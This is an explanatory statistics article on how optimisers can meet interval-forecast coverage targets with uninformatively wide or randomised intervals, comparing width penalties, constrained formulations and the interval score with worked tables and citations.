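# Coverage gaming: how optimisers meet coverage targets with uninformatively wide intervals, and how well width penalties prevent it

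## What a coverage target asks for, and how wide intervals meet it

An interval forecast gives a range for an unknown number and a probability that the number lies in it. For example, a commuter might say with 90% confidence that tomorrow's drive will take between 25 and 40 minutes. Central banks publish such ranges for inflation, epidemiologists publish them for case counts, and many machine-learning systems include them with their predictions, because a single best guess does not show how far off it may be.

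Coverage gaming means scoring well by widening a range instead of forecasting. It works when the reward depends on how often the range contains the truth. A commuter who says they will arrive in "between one minute and ten hours" will almost never be wrong, but that range doesn't help a colleague decide when to start a meeting.

### Coverage and width

The commuter's range is a prediction interval because it concerns a future outcome. A confidence interval gives a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the average height of all adults in a country. The width of either is its upper end minus its lower end, which is 15 minutes for the commuter. The 90% is the nominal coverage, which statisticians write as 1 − α, where α = 0.1 is the tolerated share of misses. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (Lauer, Brown and Reich, 2020) explains that if a forecaster issues a hundred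 95% intervals, about 95 of them should contain the outcome. The share that actually contain it is the hit rate, or empirical coverage. Lauer and colleagues also require the intervals to be as narrow as possible at that coverage, which the hit rate does not measure.

Formal definitions of coverage tend to set a minimum probability but no maximum. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define marginal coverage as P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is the known features of a case, C(X) is the reported range and Y is the outcome. The online notebook *Confidence Sets, Confidence Intervals* likewise requires a confidence set to contain the true value with at least the stated probability. A minimum is sensible for a user who fears misses, but an objective built from the same inequality puts no limit on width.

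Marginal coverage is coverage averaged over all cases. Suppose four in five drives fall outside rush hour, and the commuter's interval contains all of those but only half of the rush-hour drives. Marginal coverage is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, exactly on target, although anyone who relies on the interval at rush hour is wrong half the time. Conditional coverage is stricter because it requires the interval to meet the target for each kind of case separately.

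An optimiser is anything that changes a forecaster to improve its score. Most optimisers repeatedly propose a change, score the result and keep the better version. Gradient training of a neural network refines this loop by using the slope of the objective to choose each small change. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen because the loop keeps any change that raises the score, including changes that don't improve the quality the score was meant to measure.

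Forecasting competitions offer mild examples. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention scored influenza forecasts by the probability they gave to the true peak week plus or minus one week. Lauer and colleagues note that even a high-scoring model could have scored higher under this rule by reporting probabilities that differed from its own predictions.

### A standard normal outcome at 90%

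For a simple example of this failure, suppose the outcome follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and the nominal coverage is 90%. An interval from −h to h contains the outcome with probability 2Φ(h) − 1, where Φ(h) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below h. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives h = 1.645, so the interval needs to be only 3.29 wide.

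No other interval with 90% coverage is as short. For example, the interval from −1.40 to 2.07 also covers 90%, but it is 3.47 wide. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) derives the general condition for the shortest interval, which is that the probability density is equal at both ends.

An optimiser now chooses h and is penalised only if the hit rate falls below 90%, by the size of the shortfall. The table compares this penalty with one for any deviation from 90%, both in percentage points.

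| Half-width h | Width | Hit rate | Charge for shortfall only | Charge for any deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 2.00 | 68.3% | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| 1.645 | 3.29 | 90.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2.000 | 4.00 | 95.4% | 0 | 5.4 |
| 3.000 | 6.00 | 99.7% | 0 | 9.7 |
| 10.000 | 20.00 | 100.0% | 0 | 10.0 |

The shortfall penalty is zero for every half-width of 1.645 or more, so a half-width of 10, which would miss less than once in 10²² draws, scores the same as 1.645. Below 1.645, widening the interval reduces the shortfall and therefore the penalty. Above 1.645, the penalty's slope is exactly zero, so gradient training that starts at a half-width of 10 stays there.

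Sampling noise makes the problem worse, because an optimiser observes only a count of hits over a batch of scored cases, not true coverage. With batches of 100, an honest forecaster scores fewer than 90 hits in about 42% of them, and its average penalty is about 1.2 percentage points. Widening the half-width from 1.645 to 2 brings the share of failing batches below 1%. The objective then favours padded intervals over honest ones, instead of scoring them equally.

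Askanazi and colleagues make a similar criticism using decision theory. In their game, a forecaster is penalised for the length of the interval, and an adversary sets the penalty for misses. The resulting rule admits only intervals that reach nominal coverage, then prefers the shortest. They object that the coverage part of this rule has no penalty for overshooting but an infinite one for undershooting, so the rule cannot rank two forecasts that both fall slightly short.

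### Charging for overshoot as well

An obvious fix is to penalise any deviation from 90% coverage, above or below. In theory, this works for a forecaster that always reports the same symmetric interval, because only a half-width of 1.645 avoids the penalty. But at a half-width of 10, the hit rate changes by only about 10⁻²² per unit of half-width, which is far too little for gradient training to follow, though a search that compared half-widths of 10 and 2 directly would choose 2.

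The larger loophole is that a forecaster can change its interval from one forecast to the next. It can report the whole number line nine times in ten and an empty set the tenth time. Because the line always contains the outcome and the empty set never does, the hit rate is exactly 90%, with zero deviation from the target, even though the forecaster has not looked at any data. The blog post *Confidence intervals* (2019) describes a 95% version that rolls a 20-sided die and reports an empty set on a 20 and all real numbers otherwise. The post calls this a valid confidence interval procedure by the formal definition, "just a stupid one".

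A predictor can also meet the target without randomness. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) describe a "trivial predictor" that issues infinite and empty sets on a fixed schedule. Its hit rate equals the target exactly at the end of every cycle, regardless of the data. They call coverage alone "a meaningless metric".

A serious method can behave partly like the die. Liu and colleagues compared algorithms that adjust interval widths day by day, using American Express share prices from 2008 to 2018 and a nominal coverage of 95%. One established algorithm, DtACI (dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference), had a hit rate of 95.6% and a median width of 12.6, not much more than the 11.5 of their own method. But its interval was infinite on at least a tenth of the days, which neither the hit rate nor the median would reveal.

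The mixture also satisfies conditional coverage. Because it ignores the features of a case, it covers 90% of drives at rush hour and 90% at other times. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a stronger result for features that vary continuously, so that no exact value recurs. With such features, any procedure that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data must return a set of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α.

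The proof alters the distribution slightly, so that with some tiny probability the next case is exactly the pair (x, y), where x is any feature value and y is any outcome. A training sample will almost certainly not contain this pair, so the procedure behaves as it did before. Under the altered distribution, y is the only outcome that occurs at x, so the guarantee requires the set at x to contain y with probability at least 1 − α. The same holds for every number on the line, because y was arbitrary, so in this setting a procedure with the full guarantee is no more informative than the die.

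Requiring 90% coverage conditional on the report itself excludes the mixture, because the hit rate is 100% whenever the forecaster reports the whole line and 0% whenever it reports the empty set. *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021) points to this as an advantage of its stricter guarantee, and *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses a related condition to stop forecasters from overcovering with some thresholds and undercovering with others. A constant half-width of 10 also fails such a test, but a forecaster that knows very little can still pass it.

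### Why widening is the easy direction

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, built a simulation that isolates the role of forecasters' knowledge. Each day, a state, which can be thought of as the latest condition of the atmosphere, is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The outcome is that state plus standard normal noise. Four forecasters issued predictions for 10,000 such days.

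| Forecaster | What the forecast rests on | Hit rate of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The day's state, used correctly | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | The day's state, put through one of three flawed rules at random | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | The day's state, blurred by a random shift | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | The long-run record only | 90.7% | 4.65 |

The four forecasters have practically the same hit rate. The climatological forecaster reports the same interval every day, and that interval still contains the outcome 90% of the time. Only the interval's width shows that the forecaster ignores the state.

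An optimiser can raise this forecaster's coverage from 90% to 99.9% by doubling the interval's width, and widening would work just as well on an outcome that nobody had studied. If the forecaster instead cuts the width to 3.29 without learning anything more, coverage drops to about 76%. To keep 90% coverage at that width, it has to find out the day's state and move the interval accordingly.

A propose-and-score loop will therefore tend to find widening first. Widening takes one adjustment and never lowers the hit rate on any case, whereas learning to predict the state takes data and many steps, some of which go wrong. Askanazi and colleagues prefer the shorter of two calibrated forecasts for the same reason, that it presumably rests on better information.

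### Honest width

A wide interval can also be correct. The ideal forecaster in the simulation knows everything knowable about the day and still needs a width of 3.29. If the standard deviation of the noise were three times as large, the forecaster would need a width of 9.87. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) studies the models that grade a language model's answers during training, and uses a wide interval around a grade to mark an answer that the grading model cannot grade reliably. Pressure to narrow every interval would remove this information about which grades are unreliable.

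Whether an interval is gamed thus depends on what the forecaster knows, but a scorer usually sees only the interval and the outcome. A forecaster in the simulation that knows the day's state could centre an interval on that state and pad the width to 4.65. It would then cover 98% of outcomes, and the excess coverage would reveal the padding. If it instead ignored the state and reported the climatological interval, it would cover 90%, and its record would match that of a forecaster that knows nothing, so no check on coverage could tell them apart. A reward for narrowness at least gives the informed forecaster a reason to use its knowledge.

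### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues generalise this into the principle that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration is the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes, and correct coverage is one part of it. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for intervals means how narrow they are, and it depends on the forecasts alone. Under this principle, narrowness counts in a forecaster's favour only if the forecasts are calibrated.

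The effect of minimising width depends on which kind of calibration is required first. Suppose that drive times are normally distributed around their expected length, with a standard deviation of 1 minute for half of all drives (the easy ones) and 3 minutes for the other half (the hard ones). Intervals that cover 90% of each kind have an average width of 6.58 minutes. An optimiser that minimises average width subject only to marginal coverage can reduce this to 6.27 minutes by covering 96% of the easy drives and 84% of the hard ones. It still meets the 90% target overall, but people on the hard drives get less coverage than the target promises. Gneiting and colleagues construct similar cases for whole distributions, and they only conjecture that their principle is equivalent to ideal forecasting.

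The remedies differ in how they control interval width. A width penalty grows with the width of the interval, so padding counts against the forecaster. A width-calibration penalty applies only to width beyond what the forecaster's errors or the nominal coverage warrant. A hit-rate blend combines the hit rate and the width into one number, often by adding them, and *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) bases a reward on both quantities because coverage alone may encourage excessively wide intervals. Proper scoring rules, such as the interval score, penalise width and misses so that no other report has a better expected score than the honest one. Recalibration on held-out data, best known in the form of conformal prediction, sets the width from the model's errors on cases kept out of training instead of leaving it to the optimiser.

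## Theory: adding hit rate and width together

The simplest hit-rate blend credits the forecaster for each hit and charges a fixed price for each unit of width. As a loss, where lower is better, it is

λ × width − hit,

where hit is 1 if the interval contained the outcome and 0 otherwise, and λ is the price. At λ = 0.02 per minute, a commuter's 15-minute interval costs 0.3. The loss is then −0.7 if the drive time falls inside the interval and 0.3 if it falls outside. Over many cases, the average loss is λ times the average width, minus the hit rate.

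### A fixed price for width

If the forecaster moves the upper end of an interval outward by a tiny distance ε, the width penalty rises by λε and the chance of a hit rises by ε times the outcome's probability density at that end. Widening therefore raises the expected score only while that density is above λ. The same holds at the lower end. If the density has a single peak, the best interval contains exactly those outcomes whose density exceeds λ.

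Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008), in *Trading Bias for Precision*, write the same loss as the set's size plus a penalty of c for a miss, where c is 1/λ. They let the forecaster report any set, and the best one consists of all points with density above 1/c. If the density has several peaks, this set can have separate pieces.

A fixed penalty λ per unit of width stops padding. For a standard normal outcome and a half-width of 10, each further unit of half-width adds 2λ to the loss and gains practically no hits, so gradient training narrows the interval. A penalty on coverage shortfall alone is flat at that width, so it does not narrow the interval. The combined loss also rewards better-informed forecasts. In the weather simulation of Gneiting and colleagues, with λ = 0.103, the ideal forecaster has an expected loss of −0.56, while the climatological forecaster's is at best −0.43.

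However, the nominal coverage does not appear anywhere in the loss. For a normal outcome with standard deviation σ, the density at a distance of z standard deviations from the mean is φ(z)/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. Setting this equal to λ gives φ(z) = λσ. The online textbook chapter *Interval Estimation II* solves this for the best half-width in standard deviations:

z = √(−2 ln(λσ√(2π))).

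Coverage is then 2Φ(z) − 1, which depends on σ. In the chapter's example, the penalty per unit of width is 0.2 and σ = 1, and the best interval covers only about 76%. To get 90% coverage at σ = 1, the penalty has to be φ(1.645), or about 0.103. In the table, the penalty stays at that value and only σ changes.

| Standard deviation | Width of the 90% interval | Width of the best report | Coverage of the best report |
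|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 2.02 | 96% |
| 1 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 90% |
| 2 | 6.58 | 4.59 | 75% |
| 3 | 9.87 | 4.28 | 52% |
| 4 | 13.16 | 0 | 0% |

Coverage is above the target for predictable outcomes and below it for unpredictable ones. Width is also an unreliable guide to uncertainty, because the best interval widens until σ reaches 2.35, where it is 4.69 wide, and then narrows as the forecaster becomes even less certain.

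### The Casella paradox

When σ exceeds about 3.87, the density peaks below 0.103. Widening the interval then always adds more penalty than it gains from hits, so the best report is a single point, which almost never contains the outcome.

Askanazi and colleagues give a lower threshold because they compare only two reports, the correct interval and a point. The point has an expected loss of 0, and the correct interval has an expected loss of 2λzσ − (1 − α), where z is now the half-width that gives nominal coverage (1.645 for 90%). The correct interval has the lower expected loss only if λ is below (1 − α)/(2zσ). At λ = 0.103, the 90% interval has a higher expected loss than a point once σ passes about 2.65. When σ is between 2.65 and 3.87, a narrower interval has a lower expected loss than either. At σ = 3, for example, the expected loss is 0.12 for the 90% interval, 0 for the point and −0.08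 for an interval of width 4.28.

Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, studied this behaviour for Student's t, the distribution behind the usual confidence interval for a mean when the spread of the data is unknown. The width of that interval is proportional to the sample's standard deviation, so it changes from sample to sample. A hit reduces the loss by at most 1, so any interval wider than 1/λ has a positive loss even when it contains the truth. A statistician could therefore lower the expected loss by using the standard interval for most samples and a single point whenever the interval would be wider than 1/λ. The blogger madhadron, in *Asymptotically heavier tailed distributions*, summarises the result more broadly, saying that in the most common cases, estimators that collapse to single points or to the empty set strictly dominate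 the standard ones.

Paradoxically, the margin of error disappears for the noisiest samples, which need it most. Rice and colleagues attribute this to a width penalty that can grow without limit while the reward for a hit is bounded.

They also object that c is hard to interpret, because its units are the reciprocal of a density and its meaning changes with sample size. Quadrupling a sample halves the standard error of its mean, so a value of c that gave 90% coverage for the smaller sample gives about 96% for the larger one. Switching the commuter's data from minutes to seconds makes every standard deviation 60 times as large, so if λ stays the same, intervals that were sensible in minutes can collapse to points.

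One response is to scale the price to the spread. A statistics exercise sheet, *MS 2017 HW5* (2017), charges b/σ per unit of width, which makes coverage the same at every σ. If the half-width is c times the sample's standard deviation, the best c satisfies

b = (1/√(2π)) × (ν/(ν + c²))^((ν+1)/2),

where ν is the degrees of freedom, one less than the number of observations. As ν grows, this approaches the known-σ condition φ(c) = b. With b = 0.103 and only six observations, coverage is about 85%, so the price has to depend on sample size as well. The scorer also needs the true σ to work out the charge. If the forecaster supplies it, overstating σ makes width cheaper.

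### A charge that levels off

Casella and colleagues proposed replacing the linear penalty with a function of width that levels off. According to madhadron, the function's limit must be exactly 1. If the limit were higher, the penalty for a wide interval would again exceed the reward for a hit. With a lower limit, say 0.9, the whole number line would score −0.1 for any outcome, and a forecaster facing enough uncertainty could do no better. There is also a condition on how quickly the penalty approaches its limit, compared with the tails of the outcome's distribution.

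The form that Askanazi and colleagues discuss is

width/(width + λ) − hit.

Here λ is the width at which the penalty reaches one half. For normally distributed outcomes, this form prevents the collapse to a point, because some wide interval always scores better than a point. But it again rewards widening, as the table shows for λ = 1.

| Standard deviation | Width of the best report | Coverage of the best report | Expected loss of the best report | Expected loss of the 90% interval |
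|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 95.8% | −0.669 | −0.653 |
| 1 | 4.45 | 97.4% | −0.157 | −0.133 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 99.9% | −0.014 | +0.071 |

At σ = 10, the forecaster can nearly double the width of its 90% interval, from 32.9 to 64.1. This raises coverage by about ten percentage points, while the charge rises only from 0.970 to 0.985. The wider the honest interval already is, the less further padding adds to the charge.

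Changing λ does not help, because for a normal outcome the best report covers at least 94% whatever the value of λ. Its coverage depends only on the ratio s = σ/λ, and the endpoint condition becomes φ(z) = s/(1 + 2sz)². For a given z, the right-hand side is at most 1/(8z), so z × φ(z) is at most 1/8. This rules out every half-width between about 0.33 and 1.90 standard deviations, including the 1.645 needed for 90%. Half-widths below 0.33 that satisfy the condition score worse than slightly narrower or wider ones, so the best half-width is at least about 1.90.

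The bounded charge also lets reports that contain no information score better than informative ones. The whole number line always hits and has a charge of 1, while the empty set never hits and has a charge of 0, so both have a loss of exactly 0. Randomly reporting the whole line 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise meets a 90% target, also with an expected loss of 0. An honest 90% interval wider than 9λ has a positive loss, so it ranks below this mixture. Under the linear charge, the mixture has an infinite expected loss because the charge for the whole line is infinite.

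Gradient training can also fail to find the best width. With λ = 1 and σ = 1, the penalty at first rises by 1 per unit of width, while the hit rate rises by at most 0.40, the peak density. An interval that starts narrower than about 0.62 therefore shrinks to a point, even though a much wider interval would score better. Rice and colleagues write that bounded penalties of this kind "have not been generally adopted".

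Multiplying hit rate and width terms does not hold coverage constant either. Askanazi and colleagues describe a rule by Schlag and van der Weele for outcomes that lie in a known range. A miss scores 0 and a hit scores (1 − width/range)^λ, so λ now controls how fast the score falls as width grows. With a range of 20 and λ = 1, the best interval for a normal outcome centred in the range covers about 95% when σ is 1 and about 87% when σ is 2. The coverage width-based criterion, which engineers use to train neural networks, also multiplies width by a coverage term.

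### Two requirements that conflict

Askanazi and colleagues ask whether any loss could rank interval forecasts properly when the scorer knows only the nominal coverage. They want two things from such a loss. First, enough extra coverage should make up for some extra width, the loss should avoid the Casella paradox, and its expected value should be lowest for the shortest interval with exactly the nominal coverage. Second, the scorer should be able to evaluate the loss without knowing the distribution that generates the outcomes or which quantiles the forecasters used as endpoints.

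Their game between a forecaster and an adversary shows the limits of a variable coverage penalty. The forecaster's loss is width + δ × (hit − (1 − α)). The adversary, who wants the forecaster to miss, chooses a δ that is zero or negative. If the forecaster's interval covers more than 90%, the adversary sets δ to zero, so the extra width only adds to the loss. If it covers less, the adversary makes δ infinitely negative. The forecaster's best choice is therefore the shortest interval that covers exactly 90%, for any distribution. But every forecast that falls short gets the same infinite penalty, so the scorer can't compare two of them.

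Capping the adversary's penalty at K makes the comparison possible. The expected loss becomes width plus K times any shortfall in coverage. For normal outcomes with K = 9.7, which is 1/0.103, the best report covers exactly 90% for every σ up to 1. At σ = 2 it covers only 75%, as under the linear blend, because narrowing the interval reduces the loss by more than the penalty adds. Raising K to 97 extends the correct range to σ = 10. At σ = 1, however, a forecast that covers 89% then has the same expected loss as one that covers 90% with an interval almost 30% wider. The scorer must know roughly how variable the outcomes are to choose a cap that is high enough but not needlessly harsh.

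Askanazi and colleagues also consider penalising the logarithm of width, which removes the dependence on units. With K = 1, one percentage point of shortfall then adds the same penalty as one percent more width. For a normal outcome at 95% nominal coverage, lowering coverage by one point shortens the interval by about 4%, so they suggest a K of 5 or more. But the logarithm falls without limit as width approaches zero, and they acknowledge that forecasters who knew the rule would have an incentive to report intervals of zero length.

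Their negative result covers every smooth loss that depends only on width and on whether the interval hit. Let M(w, 1) be the loss for an interval of width w that hits and M(w, 0) the loss for one that misses. If p is the coverage of the best interval and f is the density at its endpoints, then

p × M′(w, 1) + (1 − p) × M′(w, 0) = f × (M(w, 0) − M(w, 1)),

where M′ is the rate at which the loss grows with width. The left side is the cost of a little more width, and the right side is the value of the extra hits. Askanazi and colleagues show that the density must be the same at both endpoints, as it is for the shortest interval. Coverage, however, still depends on the parameters of the loss, and setting those correctly requires the distribution.

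A standard normal distribution and a Laplace distribution with scale 0.714 have the same shortest 90% interval, but the density at its ends is 0.103 for the normal and 0.070 for the Laplace, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Because width and coverage are identical, the left side of the equation is the same in both cases, but the right side differs because f differs. No single loss of this type can therefore make the correct interval the best report for both distributions. Under the linear blend with λ = 0.103, the best report covers 90% of the normal outcomes and about 85% of the Laplace ones.

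One value of λ does work if the scorer knows that every outcome is normal with the same known standard deviation. The result doesn't cover losses such as the interval score, which depend on how far the outcome fell outside the interval, not only on whether it did. Askanazi and colleagues go further, concluding that forecasters might do better to publish whole probability distributions, for which proper scoring rules already exist.

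### Adjusting the price until coverage is right

A scorer who doesn't know the right price in advance can look for it. The aim is then to minimise average width subject to a miss rate of at most α. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to form the Lagrangian,

average width + μ × (miss rate − α),

where the multiplier μ is the price of a miss. For a fixed μ, this has the same best reports as the linear blend with λ = 1/μ. The difference is that μ now changes during the search. If the forecaster misses too often, the scorer raises μ, and if it misses too rarely, the scorer lowers it. For continuous outcomes, the search can stop where the miss rate equals α.

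Evans, Hansen and Stark (2005), in *Minimax expected measure confidence sets for restricted location parameters*, treat coverage as a constraint, citing the undesirable intervals that a combined loss can produce. They require at least the nominal coverage for every possible value of the unknown quantity, then minimise the worst-case expected size of the set. In one example, they estimate a normal mean known to lie between −3 and 3 from an observation with standard deviation 1. The usual 95% interval, cut off at those limits, has an expected length of up to 3.8. The minimax procedure reduces that maximum to 3.3, so a forecaster can use prior knowledge to narrow its intervals without falling below the required coverage.

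In a forecasting problem, however, the search usually adjusts μ using the overall hit rate, which measures only marginal coverage. In the earlier mix of easy and hard drives, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 minutes, covering 90% of each kind requires a width penalty of 0.103 per minute for the easy drives and 0.034 for the hard ones. A single penalty of about 0.049 for both kinds gives 90% coverage overall.

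| Rule for setting widths | Coverage, easy drives | Coverage, hard drives | Average width (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same width for every drive | 100% | 80% | 7.69 |
| 90% coverage for each kind | 90% | 90% | 6.58 |
| One price for all drives | 96% | 84% | 6.27 |

A single width penalty gives the shortest intervals for a given hit rate because it adds width where it gains the most hits. The last minute of width on an easy drive gains as many hits as the last minute on a hard one, so moving width between them cannot raise the hit rate. *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) uses a similar example with two levels of noise. In that example, the shortest intervals with 90% marginal coverage have the same probability density at their endpoints in both groups. They differ from equal-width intervals and from intervals that cover 90% of each group.

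An optimiser that finds this solution meets the target exactly and reports no interval wider than the gain in coverage justifies, but it still undercovers the hard-to-predict drives. Kiyani and colleagues add a separate coverage constraint for each group that the user names. In the drive example, this sets a separate trade-off between width and coverage for each kind of drive. It restores 90% coverage for both kinds and increases the average width by about 0.3 minutes. The method does not protect coverage for groups that the user does not name.

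Bach (2025), in *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs Between Size*, takes the argument to its limit, where every case needs its own multiplier. Instead of guessing those multipliers, Bach's method learns the best set for every possible price at once. It trains a function g(x, y), where x is the features of a case and y is a candidate outcome. For a miss price of μ, the reported set contains every y for which g(x, y) is at least −μ. Adding up the blend's loss over all values of μ gives a training loss that no longer contains any price. When size is additive, so that the size of two separate pieces is the sum of their sizes, this loss is

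(integral of g(x, z) over all candidate outcomes z) + ½ g(x, y)²,

where y is the outcome that occurred. The best g is minus the reciprocal of the outcome's density, which makes each reported set the same density threshold as in the linear blend. The forecaster can then choose a price separately for each case to reach its estimate of 90% coverage there.

This method avoids the conflict that Askanazi and colleagues describe because it requires more than one interval per case. The forecaster has to supply a nested family of sets, and g determines the whole distribution. Bach reports that the method outperforms those that aim for marginal coverage, including one with a single multiplier, but only on synthetic data. The method also doesn't guarantee conditional coverage from a finite sample.

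### When a fixed price is right

These objections all assume that the user wants 90% coverage. Some users instead know how much extra width and misses cost them. Suppose a warehouse rents a loading bay for £0.50 a minute and pays a £10 fee if the lorry arrives outside the reserved time. Reserving a minute is worthwhile only if the lorry has at least a 5% chance of arriving in that minute, so λ is 0.05 per minute, the ratio of the two costs.

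If arrival times are normal with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the best reservation lasts 9.7 minutes and covers 67% of arrivals. Its expected cost is about £8.17, compared with £9.22 for a 90% interval and £10 for no reservation. Above a standard deviation of about 8 minutes, the warehouse should not reserve the bay. Shrinking the interval to nothing when uncertainty is high looks paradoxical for a confidence interval, but here it saves money. The warehouse would mislead people only if it published its reservations as 90% forecasts.

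In *Set-valued classification*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021) defend this view for a related problem, in which a classifier may give several labels for one image. One of the objectives they survey is the error rate plus λ times the number of labels, and the classifier that minimises it includes every label with a probability of at least λ. Other formulations cap the number of labels or the error rate, either for each image or on average. Chzhen and colleagues write that no formulation is uniformly better than the others and none is "incorrect", because they suit different applications. λ is also easier to interpret for labels than for intervals. It is the smallest probability that justifies adding a label, and because labels are counted, it doesn't depend on a choice of units.

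A linear blend can also help statisticians find a procedure with good width and good coverage, even if they have no particular trade-off between the two in mind. Casella and Hwang (1991), in *Evaluating Confidence Sets Using Loss Functions*, derive the exact conditions under which the procedure with the best worst case under the blend also has the best worst case on volume and coverage separately. They use this result to construct confidence sets for several normal means whose variance is unknown.

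Even for a user with a real price for width, adding hit rate and width together is suitable only if every miss does equal harm. That is true for the warehouse if the fee is the same whether the lorry is one minute or an hour late. Rice and colleagues see the condition as similarly plausible in drug licensing and legal judgments, where a decision is final and only its correctness matters. They find it implausible for most scientific estimates, because a near miss is usually better than a distant one.

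## Theory: scoring rules that tie width to error

Under the interval score, a near miss costs less than a distant one. Robert Winkler proposed the score in 1972, and many authors call it the Winkler score. It is

(u − l) + (2/α) × distance,

where l and u are the lower and upper ends of the interval. The distance runs from the outcome to the nearer end, and it is zero if the interval contains the outcome. Lower scores are better. At 90% nominal coverage, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance costs 20 times as much as a unit of width. If the commuter forecasts 25 to 40 minutes, a 30-minute drive scores 15, a 41-minute drive scores 35 and a 50-minute drive scores 215.

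The score penalises both needless width and overconfidence. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast financial returns, calls these faults "cowardice" and "recklessness".

### Why the honest interval scores best

Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end u of an interval by a tiny distance ε. The extra width adds ε to the score. Whenever the outcome Y lies above the interval, the miss also shrinks by ε, which reduces the penalty by (2/α)ε. The average reduction is therefore (2/α)ε × P(Y > u), so raising the upper end lowers the expected score as long as the outcome has more than an α/2 chance of exceeding u. The same argument applies to the lower end.

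The best interval therefore runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile. For 90% coverage, these are the 5% and 95% quantiles, the values that the outcome has a 5% and a 95% chance of falling below. Statisticians call this interval equal-tailed, because the outcome is as likely to fall above it as below it.

For a standard normal outcome and an interval from −h to h, the expected score at 90% is

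2h + 40 × [φ(h) − h(1 − Φ(h))].

| Half-width h | Width | Expected charge for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.96 | 15.96 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| 1.645 | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.34 | 4.34 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 0.02 | 6.02 |
| 10 | 20.00 | 0.00 | 20.00 |

The interval score has no λ to tune, because the gain from widening an interval at one end depends on the probability of a miss on that side, which has no units, rather than on the density at the endpoint. At a standard deviation of 4, the best interval under the linear blend with λ = 0.103 collapses to a point (the Casella paradox), but the interval score is still lowest for the correct 90% interval.

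Rice and colleagues reach the same rule by asking how much precision a user would give up to reduce a miss. Their loss is α times the interval's half-width plus the distance by which it misses, which equals the interval score multiplied by α/2. Some users face such costs directly. Suppose the warehouse paid £0.50 in rent for each minute it reserved and £10 for each minute by which a lorry missed its slot, instead of £10 per miss. Its total cost would be half the 90% interval score, so it should reserve the 90% interval however variable the arrivals are.

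### Mixing wide and narrow intervals

Randomising between intervals does not help either. For any given outcome, the width is linear in the two endpoints, and the distance is zero up to a point and then rises at a constant rate, so the score is convex in the endpoints. Whatever the outcome, reporting the interval halfway between two others therefore scores at least as well as tossing a coin between them does on average. For a standard normal outcome, tossing a coin between half-widths of 1 and 3 gives an expected score of 5.67, while always reporting a half-width of 2 gives 4.34.

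The forecaster that reports the whole number line 90% of the time now has an infinite expected score. A finite version could report −3 to 3 about 90% of the time and the single point 0 otherwise. Its intervals would still contain the outcome 90% of the time, but its expected score would be 6.99 instead of 4.13.

Convexity also helps gradient training, because any local minimum of the expected score is a global minimum. For a standard normal outcome, the slope of the expected score with respect to half-width is −18 at a half-width of zero and +2 at a half-width of 10, so training widens intervals that are too narrow and narrows those that are too wide. However, the expected score is convex in the interval's endpoints, not in the weights of a neural network that computes them.

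### Rewarding knowledge

In Gneiting and colleagues' weather simulation, the ideal and climatological forecasters both cover 90% of outcomes, but their expected interval scores are 4.13 and 5.83, respectively (lower is better). A forecaster that knows the day's state but pads its interval to the climatological width of 4.65 scores 4.79. A forecaster therefore improves its score by using its knowledge of the day's state, and improves it further by removing the padding.

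*Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) compares methods for putting 95% intervals around statistical estimates. A worst-case bound contained the true value every time, but it was so wide that its interval score exceeded 10, compared with 0.276 for the best valid method.

Minimising average width shifted coverage from hard-to-predict drives to easy ones. The interval score also prevents this, because a forecaster gets the best expected score for each drive by reporting that drive's own 90% interval.

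| Rule for setting widths | Coverage, easy / hard | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same width for every drive | 100% / 80% | 7.69 | 10.53 |
| One price for all drives | 96% / 84% | 6.27 | 8.58 |
| 90% coverage for each kind | 90% / 90% | 6.58 | 8.25 |

These incentives work only if the scorer counts every case. A single infinite interval makes the average score infinite, so *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) averages over finite intervals only and reports the share of infinite ones separately. This works for a reader who sees both numbers, but an optimiser trained only on the average could cut it from 8.25 to 4.13 by reporting an infinite interval for every hard drive.

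### Which intervals a score can elicit

A forecast target is elicitable if some scoring rule makes the honest report the unique best one. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, ask which kinds of interval have this property. The equal-tailed interval does, and the interval score is one of several rules that elicit it. Essentially all the others have the same structure but first rescale the endpoints and the outcome with an increasing function, such as a logarithm.

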